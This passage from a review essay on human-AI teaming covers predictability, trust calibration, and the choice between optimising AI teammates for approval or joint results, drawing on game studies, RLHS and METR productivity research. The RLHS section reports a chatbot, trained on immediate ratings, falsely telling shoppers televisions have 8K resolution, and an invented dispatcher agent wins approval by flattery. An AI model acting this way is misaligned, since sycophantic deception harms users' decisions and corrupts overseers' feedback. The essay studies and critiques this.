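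It's unclear whether that would also raise ratings. We can't tell from the higher ratings in Minecraft, because the decision tree also improved people's predictions. In the target game, ratings of "I understood the bot's intentions" didn't differ between the agents. They did help predict individual choices when there were many targets (Bayes factor 5.2), but not when there were few. This is moderate evidence that understanding a partner matters to some people even when every agent displays its current target.

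An explanation could lower ratings too. Someone who learns that a Hanabi partner threw away a card because of a faulty rule has a good reason to dislike that partner. This may still be useful to a designer, because the person will know which of the partner's moves to distrust.

### Reported trust and well-placed reliance

Questionnaires measure how much people say they trust a partner. *Reliance* is acting on that trust, such as playing a card they can't see because of a partner's hint. Reliance is well placed when people act on the partner's good contributions and ignore the bad ones.

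In 2021, Siu and colleagues distinguished calibration, the overall amount of trust, from *trust resolution*, whether people trust a partner in the right situations. Suppose that over several games, a Hanabi partner gives ten colour hints, nine of which point to a playable card, and ten rank hints, five of which do. A player who expects 70 per cent of all hints to point to a playable card is right on average. But a general question about trust can't distinguish a player who acts on all 20 hints, making 14 good plays and six mistakes, from one who acts only on the colour hints, making nine good plays and one mistake.

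Predictability should help most with resolution, and it may do so without raising trust. If a partner always gives misleading rank hints when it is short of tokens, a player who has noticed can ignore those hints and use the rest. That player might report less trust than a newcomer but still rely on the partner more sensibly.

People can also rely on an AI teammate that they like less than another or whose moves they can't assess. Participant 20 in the 2021 study strongly preferred SmartBot, but could hardly have scored so well with the other-play agent without acting on many of its hints. In the chess study, one player said they had no time to judge the teammate's moves but kept relying on it because it might see further ahead.

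The chess players' choice of role is the closest these studies come to a move-by-move record of reliance on the AI. Over 1,167 moves, players chose the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. But either role leaves one decision to the AI, so the choice shows which decision people wanted to keep and is only indirect evidence of how much they trusted the AI. Their average trust score was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Nargund and colleagues interpret this as a lack of trust, although it is the midpoint of the scale.

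Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies record how often people follow or override an AI's suggestions. Researchers could already do something similar with Hanabi game logs by checking, for each hint, whether the player acted on it and whether that was the right decision given the hidden cards. They might also be able to tell when a player gives up on a partner. Siu and colleagues warn that losing trust during a game may change how hard people try and what strategy they use, and that agents trained on records of human play probably don't learn to deal with this.

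### Ratings coloured by winning

Of the 21 chess players, 13 won their game and eight lost or drew. The winners rated the AI teammate higher on all four scales, which run from 0 to 6.

| Scale | Winners' average lead | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.88 | 0.025 |
| Alignment of strategy | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| Trust | 0.92 | 0.117 |
| Satisfaction | 0.97 | 0.220 |

Only the result for cohesion is significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for testing four scales. But the gaps are all similar in size, and with so few players, the study could easily have missed a real effect on trust. The 95 per cent interval for trust runs from −0.25 to 2.10 points.

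Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that winning made people kinder, because weaker players had both a better chance of winning and a good reason to admire their teammate. The teammate always played at a rating of 1500, while participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and each faced an opponent near their own level. A player rated 600 had a teammate much stronger than the opponent, while a player rated 2000 had one much weaker. The regressions behind these figures include only the result of the game, so they can't separate the two explanations.

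The problem matters most in studies where one agent clearly scored higher, as PIP did in Burrito-PO.

### Other problems with the measurements

The questionnaires make it hard to isolate predictability. In the 2025 Hanabi study, "The bot is predictable" is one of the six statements behind the teamwork rating, so any link between predictability and that rating is partly circular. Other statements cover trust and whether the player and the agent understand each other's intentions. Attig and colleagues' cooperativity questionnaire also includes a statement on predictability, and they found that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in answers. People seem to form a general opinion of a partner and answer most questions in line with it.

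Behavioural metrics have a similar problem. Siu and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of all their metrics together, but the metrics were so closely correlated that the results were unstable. Their best predictor was instantaneous coordination, which measures how closely one player's move is linked to the next. Its correlation with ratings needs caution because it comes from fitting an upside-down U, and a curve with three adjustable numbers fits seven agents quite easily. HolmesBot and a learned agent called Any-Play had the highest coordination but low ratings. Siu and colleagues suspect that these two agents coordinate in ways people can't follow.

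*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned questionnaire in which participants will rate how much an agent helped or harmed their score and, separately, how well it supported the way they wanted to play. They will answer only for the agents they ranked first and last. They will also say whether they would rather have played alone, which a ranking of partners can't show.

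Researchers can easily mistake an undetected difference for equality. The 2021 scores are the clearest example. The similarity between the ratings of SmartBot and the other-play agent in 2025 is also less certain than the study's size suggests. Siu and colleagues added the other-play agent late, so fewer people played with it than with any other agent.

Most participants also spend very little time with each partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used longer games than earlier Overcooked studies, partly to give agents time to adapt, but participants still played only one four-minute game with each agent. Attig and colleagues note that none of their studies examined a long-term partnership. If people need ten rounds to benefit from a flexible partner, these experiments would mostly cover the period when they still find it confusing.

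Experience with the game may matter as much as experience with the partner. In the 2021 study, most of the dislike of the other-play agent came from experts, and in Minecraft, explanations slowed experts down. In the 2025 study, 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher, but Siu and colleagues leave a separate analysis of experts and novices to future work. The two groups could have opposite preferences that the overall average doesn't show.

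### An experiment that would isolate predictability

Researchers could build three versions of an agent such as Piers that differ only in how they choose between equally good hints. One would always follow the same rule, another would follow it three-quarters of the time, and a third would choose at random. To confirm that the three are equally skilled, the researchers would run thousands of games pairing them with a program that reacts the same way to equally good hints.

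A consistent rule can still be unfamiliar, so some participants would get a version whose rule matches common human conventions, and others would get one whose rule is equally strict but unusual. If people want consistency, they should come to like both versions, but if they want familiar play, experts in particular should prefer the conventional one, at least initially.

The versions might still score differently with people, because people can plan around a consistent partner. That difference would be the part of predictability's value that works through the score. To find out what is left, researchers would need to equalise the scores without changing how the agents play, and in Hanabi they could do this with the cards. Giving the less consistent versions slightly easier decks would bring the averages together. (Simply picking out players who happened to score the same with each version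 would favour people who are unusually good at reading an erratic partner.)

Varying the difficulty of the deck while keeping the same partner would also show how much ratings depend on the score. Suppose two extra points from an easier deck raise the average rating by 0.4, and a fully consistent rule raises it by 0.6 at equal scores. Players would then value consistency about as much as three extra points a game.

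Showing that two scores are equal takes a lot of data. Suppose scores vary by about 5.5 points between games, as in the rough estimate for the 2021 study, and each person plays three games with each of two versions. A study would then need about 170 people to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that equally good versions differ by less than a point. With 12 games per version, it would need only about 43, as long as people don't differ much in how well they play with each version. Repeated play would make the scores more precise and also give people time to learn.

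On a few randomly chosen turns, the game would pause so the player could predict the partner's next move. This would measure predictability directly, rather than through players' opinions afterward. The logs would show whether players acted on hints at the right times, and players would say which partner they preferred before seeing any questions about trust or predictability. The study would include equal numbers of experts and novices and follow their ratings over sessions on several days. If players still preferred the consistent version through the twelfth game when scores were equal, that would be good evidence that people value predictability for its own sake. If the preference faded as players learned to predict the other versions, the short experiments so far would have mostly measured the effort of getting to know a partner.

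## Should a teammate be optimised for approval or for joint results?

Even a perfect experiment on predictability would leave designers with a choice when the partner people like best isn't the one that achieves the most. They can train an agent for *approval*, meaning the teammate rating or another sign that the human is satisfied, or for *joint results*, meaning the team score in a game or the team's goal in other work. Designers have good reasons to care about approval, but an agent trained to earn it can learn to please people in ways that leave them worse off, especially if they rate it before they know how things turned out.

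### Why approval matters

People can stop using a partner they dislike. In a 1997 paper on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the term *disuse* for neglecting or underusing a system that could help, often because it has given too many false alarms. Mayer and colleagues likewise expect the adoption of collaborative AI to depend on whether people accept it. In most of the game experiments, participants had to finish their rounds with each partner they were given, so the team scores largely leave out the losses from disuse.

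As an invented example, suppose a dispatcher plans 100 deliveries a day with the help of an agent. A blunt agent overrules bad routes and gets 92 parcels there on time. A considerate agent suggests changes but lets the dispatcher decide, and 84 arrive on time. Without an agent, the figure is 60. If the dispatcher switches the blunt agent off on 40 per cent of days and the considerate one on 5 per cent, the averages are

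$$0.6 \times 92 + 0.4 \times 60 = 79.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95 \times 84 + 0.05 \times 60 = 82.8.$$

The considerate agent is therefore better even if we count only deliveries. But this argument justifies optimising for approval only as far as is needed to keep people using the agent. If the dispatcher used both agents every day, a higher rating would not get any more parcels delivered on time.

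A second argument is that the human's experience is part of the team's purpose. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that AI-only teams already outperform people at a number of tasks. They suggest that in low-stakes settings, the reason to include a person may be to satisfy that person's preferences rather than to get the best outcome. Two copies of a good Hanabi program would outscore a person paired with a program, but no person would get to enjoy the game. The argument is weaker when other people depend on the result, as the dispatcher's customers do.

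Ratings may also contain information that a short run of scores misses. In four games of Hanabi, a partner that ignores warnings about valuable cards might, by chance, never lose one. A player who notices the habit has good reason to give a low rating, because it could lose the team many points over the next 40 games. But a rating alone doesn't show whether the player minded a harmful habit or just an odd move.

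### What approval can reward

Suppose a third agent agrees with every route the dispatcher proposes and praises the plan. The dispatcher enjoys working with it, but only 66 parcels arrive on time. The company may end up with an agent like this if it trains on ratings collected before the vans leave.

An agent can also earn approval by letting the human take the credit. In Overcooked, it could load every pot and let the human serve every soup. The team loses nothing if the human is quick, but if the human is slow, finished soups sit in the pots while the agent waits, and the team delivers fewer soups.

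The people harmed by a worse result often have no say in rating the AI. If a dispatcher fills in the questionnaire, for example, it leaves out the customers whose parcels arrive late. This is probably the best reason to put joint results ahead of approval, because even a fully informed user may be satisfied with something that harms others.

But joint results are also a measure that somebody chose, and they can leave out things that matter. A count of parcels delivered on time doesn't show whether the dispatcher is exhausted or whether the drivers had to speed. The two aims also don't have to conflict. In the target game, leaving the human's targets alone made the agent more popular and lowered the team's score little or not at all.

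### Helping players reach their own goals

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to help human teammates get what they wanted from a game, even if this meant winning less often. They used *Honor of Kings*, a multiplayer battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In a survey, 30 experienced players said they wanted to win, but also to earn a high personal performance score, take part in team fights, have spectacular moments and collect resources. More of them voted for the performance score than for winning.

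The researchers turned these four personal goals into rewards, for example for kills, assists, multiple kills in quick succession and resources the player picks up. The obvious way to use them is to maximise the weighted sum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G + \alpha G_H\right],$$

where $G$ is the ordinary reward for playing well, $G_H$ is the human's reward for reaching personal goals, and $\alpha$ is the weight on those goals. An agent trained this way followed its human partner around for much of the game. In tests with a program that imitates human play, the partner reached more of its goals, but the team won far less often.

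Gao and colleagues attribute this to a problem of credit. A good player gets some kills and resources without help, and the agent should earn nothing for happening to stand nearby. They therefore first trained a network to predict how much of $G_H$ the human would collect alongside an ordinary agent. Write $V_0(s)$ for that prediction in situation $s$. The *human gain* from an action is then

$$\Delta = G_H - V_0(s).$$

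Suppose a player has an 80 per cent chance of collecting a resource worth 1 point even with an ordinary agent. If the new agent stays close and the player collects it, the gain is only 0.2. If the ordinary agent usually takes the resource, leaving the player a 10 per cent chance, a new agent that steps aside and lets the player collect it produces a gain of 0.9. The program compares each gain with the average positive gain predicted for that situation, and gives the agent a bonus only when the gain is above that average. The program adds this bonus to the agent's usual training signal, and half the training takes place in teams without the human model so that the agent keeps its ability to win.

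The 30 players, half from the top 1 per cent and half from the top 30 per cent, each played 20 games. They had four agents of one type as teammates and didn't know which type. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| | Top 1%: ordinary agent | Top 1%: human-gain agent | Top 30%: ordinary agent | Top 30%: human-gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Personal performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
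| Reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players rated the human-gain agent much higher and found its behaviour more reasonable, although they won fewer games with it. One player complained that the ordinary agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

The drop in wins is less certain than the rise in ratings. If each player split their games evenly between the two agents, teams won 129 of 300 games with the ordinary agent and 115 of 300 with the human-gain agent. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. The drop is probably real, because the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games per agent. But the human tests can't show how large it is.

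The set-up may have favoured the human-gain agent. Before playing, participants read that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which an ordinary agent wasn't trained to do. They were also told to win as often as possible, but a win added only $2 to the $5 they received for each game, so the drop in the win rate cost a player about nine cents a game.

The agent never trained on satisfaction ratings, so its training did not directly reward flattery. Its rewards came from what happened to the player. But much of its appeal may come from leaving the player the credit, as when it let a player take a resource that the ordinary agent would have competed for. The player was the only human on the team. If the other four teammates had been people, they would have shared the defeats, and some of them might have wanted the resource too.

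### When people approve of bad advice

Language models give clearer evidence of what can go wrong when approval is the reward. Developers commonly train them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This can encourage *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear even when it's untrue.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot knows the full details of three products, while the shopper can learn them only by asking. Buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. A larger language model stood in for the human raters during training.

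When raters judged each conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during the chatbot's training, while the real value of the decisions fell. In one test, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it, but none did.

The shopper's expectations explain why a lie can earn a better rating than the truth. Let $m$ be what the chatbot says, $s$ the facts about the product, $b(s \mid m)$ the shopper's belief after hearing $m$, and $U(s)$ the value of the shopper's decision. In simplified form, a rating given straight away reflects

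$$\sum_s b(s \mid m)\,U(s).$$

Suppose the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution. The shopper is 90 per cent sure this is true and buys the television. The purchase seems to be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. The lie therefore gets the better rating, even though the purchase is actually worth −1.

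Liang and colleagues' remedy is *hindsight feedback*, which asks for the rating after the rater has seen the consequences. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates what happens next. The rating then reflects

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s),$$

where $P(s)$ comes from a simulator that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but it can no longer influence the rater's view of whether the television has 8K resolution. In the example, the truth now scores 0 and the lie −1.

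The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 5 right after their decision, and another after those who bought had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
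| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the honest chatbot about as much as the other one until they found out what they had bought. A designer who collected only ratings from before that point would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

The study also helps show when ratings carry useful information. People who gave higher first ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback also tended to have made better decisions, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot. Ratings may therefore be a reasonable guide to an agent's quality until designers train the agent to raise them. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

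The direct evidence on sycophancy is weaker. On a separate test where a lower score means less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685. Immediate feedback raised this to 0.700 and hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667. The reported results include no margin of error. The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

Ratings given in hindsight can also miss mistakes. People who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, they would never have found out, and their second rating couldn't have reflected the error. A teammate trained on such ratings could become too cautious when people see the results of acting but not of holding back.

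### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge a partner's contribution even when nobody has trained it to impress them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers, who brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

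Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected it to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

These tools were assistants rather than teammates, and feeling faster isn't the same as giving a good rating. But a designer who asked users whether the tool helped would have received the wrong answer. Parasuraman and Riley use *misuse*, the counterpart to disuse, to mean relying on automation too much, and the programmers who kept choosing a tool that slowed them down arguably fit that description.

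The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers. Those who had taken part in the first experiment finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4 per cent faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, and that the true effect could be much larger than measured because many people refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

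People who misjudge how much AI helps them may still have some idea which tasks it helps with. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall. These estimates come from one person's reanalysis of data with serious selection problems.

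Self-reported gains have grown since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as a polished data dashboard the project hardly needs. Measuring joint results can have the same problem, since a team that counts finished tasks could reward an agent for completing many unimportant ones.

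Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Benchmark scores for the company's models were growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much staff exaggerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

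### Three ways to combine the two aims

Designers don't have to choose only approval or only results. Write $S$ for the joint result, $A$ for approval before the outcome is known and $A'$ for approval afterwards. Three possible objectives are:

- a weighted sum, which maximises $S + wA$;
- a constraint, which maximises $S$ among agents with $A$ of at least some minimum $a$;
- hindsight approval, which maximises $A'$.

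A penalty for unpredictable moves is also a weighted sum, with predictability in place of approval. The table applies the three objectives to the dispatcher's agents, this time assuming that the dispatcher uses each agent every day. Ratings run from 1 to 7, the weight $w$ is 15, and the minimum $a$ is 4.5.

| Agent | Parcels on time ($S$) | Rating before the vans leave ($A$) | Rating the next day ($A'$) | Weighted sum |
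|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 92 | 3 | **6** | 137 |
| Considerate | **84** | 5 | 5.5 | 159 |
| Agreeable | 66 | 6.5 | 3 | **163.5** |

The weighted sum picks the agreeable agent. The constraint rules out the blunt agent and picks the considerate one, which delivers more than the agreeable one. Hindsight approval picks the blunt agent, because the dispatcher forgives its bluntness after seeing how many parcels arrived on time.

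The choice of agent depends heavily on the weight and the minimum. A weight of 15 means that one rating point is worth 15 parcels. With a weight below 4, the blunt agent would have the highest weighted sum, and with a weight between 4 and 12, the considerate one would. Nothing in the data shows which weight is right. A minimum is easier to justify, because a company can look for the rating below which people start switching the agent off.

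A weighted sum can also fail to select a good compromise. If the considerate agent delivered only 75 parcels on time, the weight would have to be above 8.5 for it to beat the blunt agent and below 6 for it to beat the agreeable one. No weight meets both conditions, but the constraint would still select the considerate agent.

A teammate can also be designed the other way round, to maximise approval while keeping the joint result above a minimum. Gao and colleagues built a similar rule into their game agent. It estimates how well the game is going and helps the human with personal goals only when that estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, it concentrates on winning. In simulated games, a higher threshold raised the win rate but reduced the help the human received.

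Hindsight approval depends on the person using the agent long enough to see the outcome. A dispatcher who switches the blunt agent off on the first morning will never see the 92 parcels arrive on time or give the agent a 6. Hindsight approval also reflects luck as well as skill. If a storm delays every van, an excellent plan may get a low rating the next day. Averaging over many days helps, as does having people rate several simulated outcomes of the same plan.

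### A leisure game, an office task and an emergency team

A weighted sum with a large weight on the player's experience suits a leisure game. The player is the main person affected, a defeat does very little harm, and anyone who isn't having fun can leave. The *Honor of Kings* players seemed happy to lose a few more games if they could play a larger part in them. Players differ, so the game could let each one set the weight, like a difficulty level. If other people are on the team, designers should also set a minimum win rate, so that the others don't lose too many games for the sake of one player's highlights.

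For much office work, approval given once the outcome is known is the better guide. A user can rarely tell right away whether a contract is sound or a program will keep running, and the quality of either is hard to express as a single score. But the consequences usually appear within weeks, and people can repair most mistakes. The company could therefore ask for a rating after a colleague has reviewed the contract or the program has run for a month. It shouldn't ask only the user. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of AI-assisted work, because they may give less biased answers than the people doing it. A colleague who has to fix the contract would also know about flaws the user may have missed.

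An AI agent on an emergency team should be optimised for the team's results, subject to a minimum level of approval from the responders. Mistakes harm the people who need rescuing, and approval ratings don't include their views. Reviewing past incidents can improve the next version of the agent, but it can't help the people already harmed. Approval still matters because responders who dislike or distrust an agent may ignore it when there's no time to argue. Above the minimum, more approval doesn't count towards the agent's objective, so it has no incentive to agree with a bad decision just to be liked.

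The agent could still reach the minimum approval score by flattering responders if the team measured approval with a questionnaire. Drills are a better test because instructors can check whether responders follow the agent's sound recommendations under pressure. The drills should also include some wrong recommendations, so that a crew that always obeys the agent fails too.
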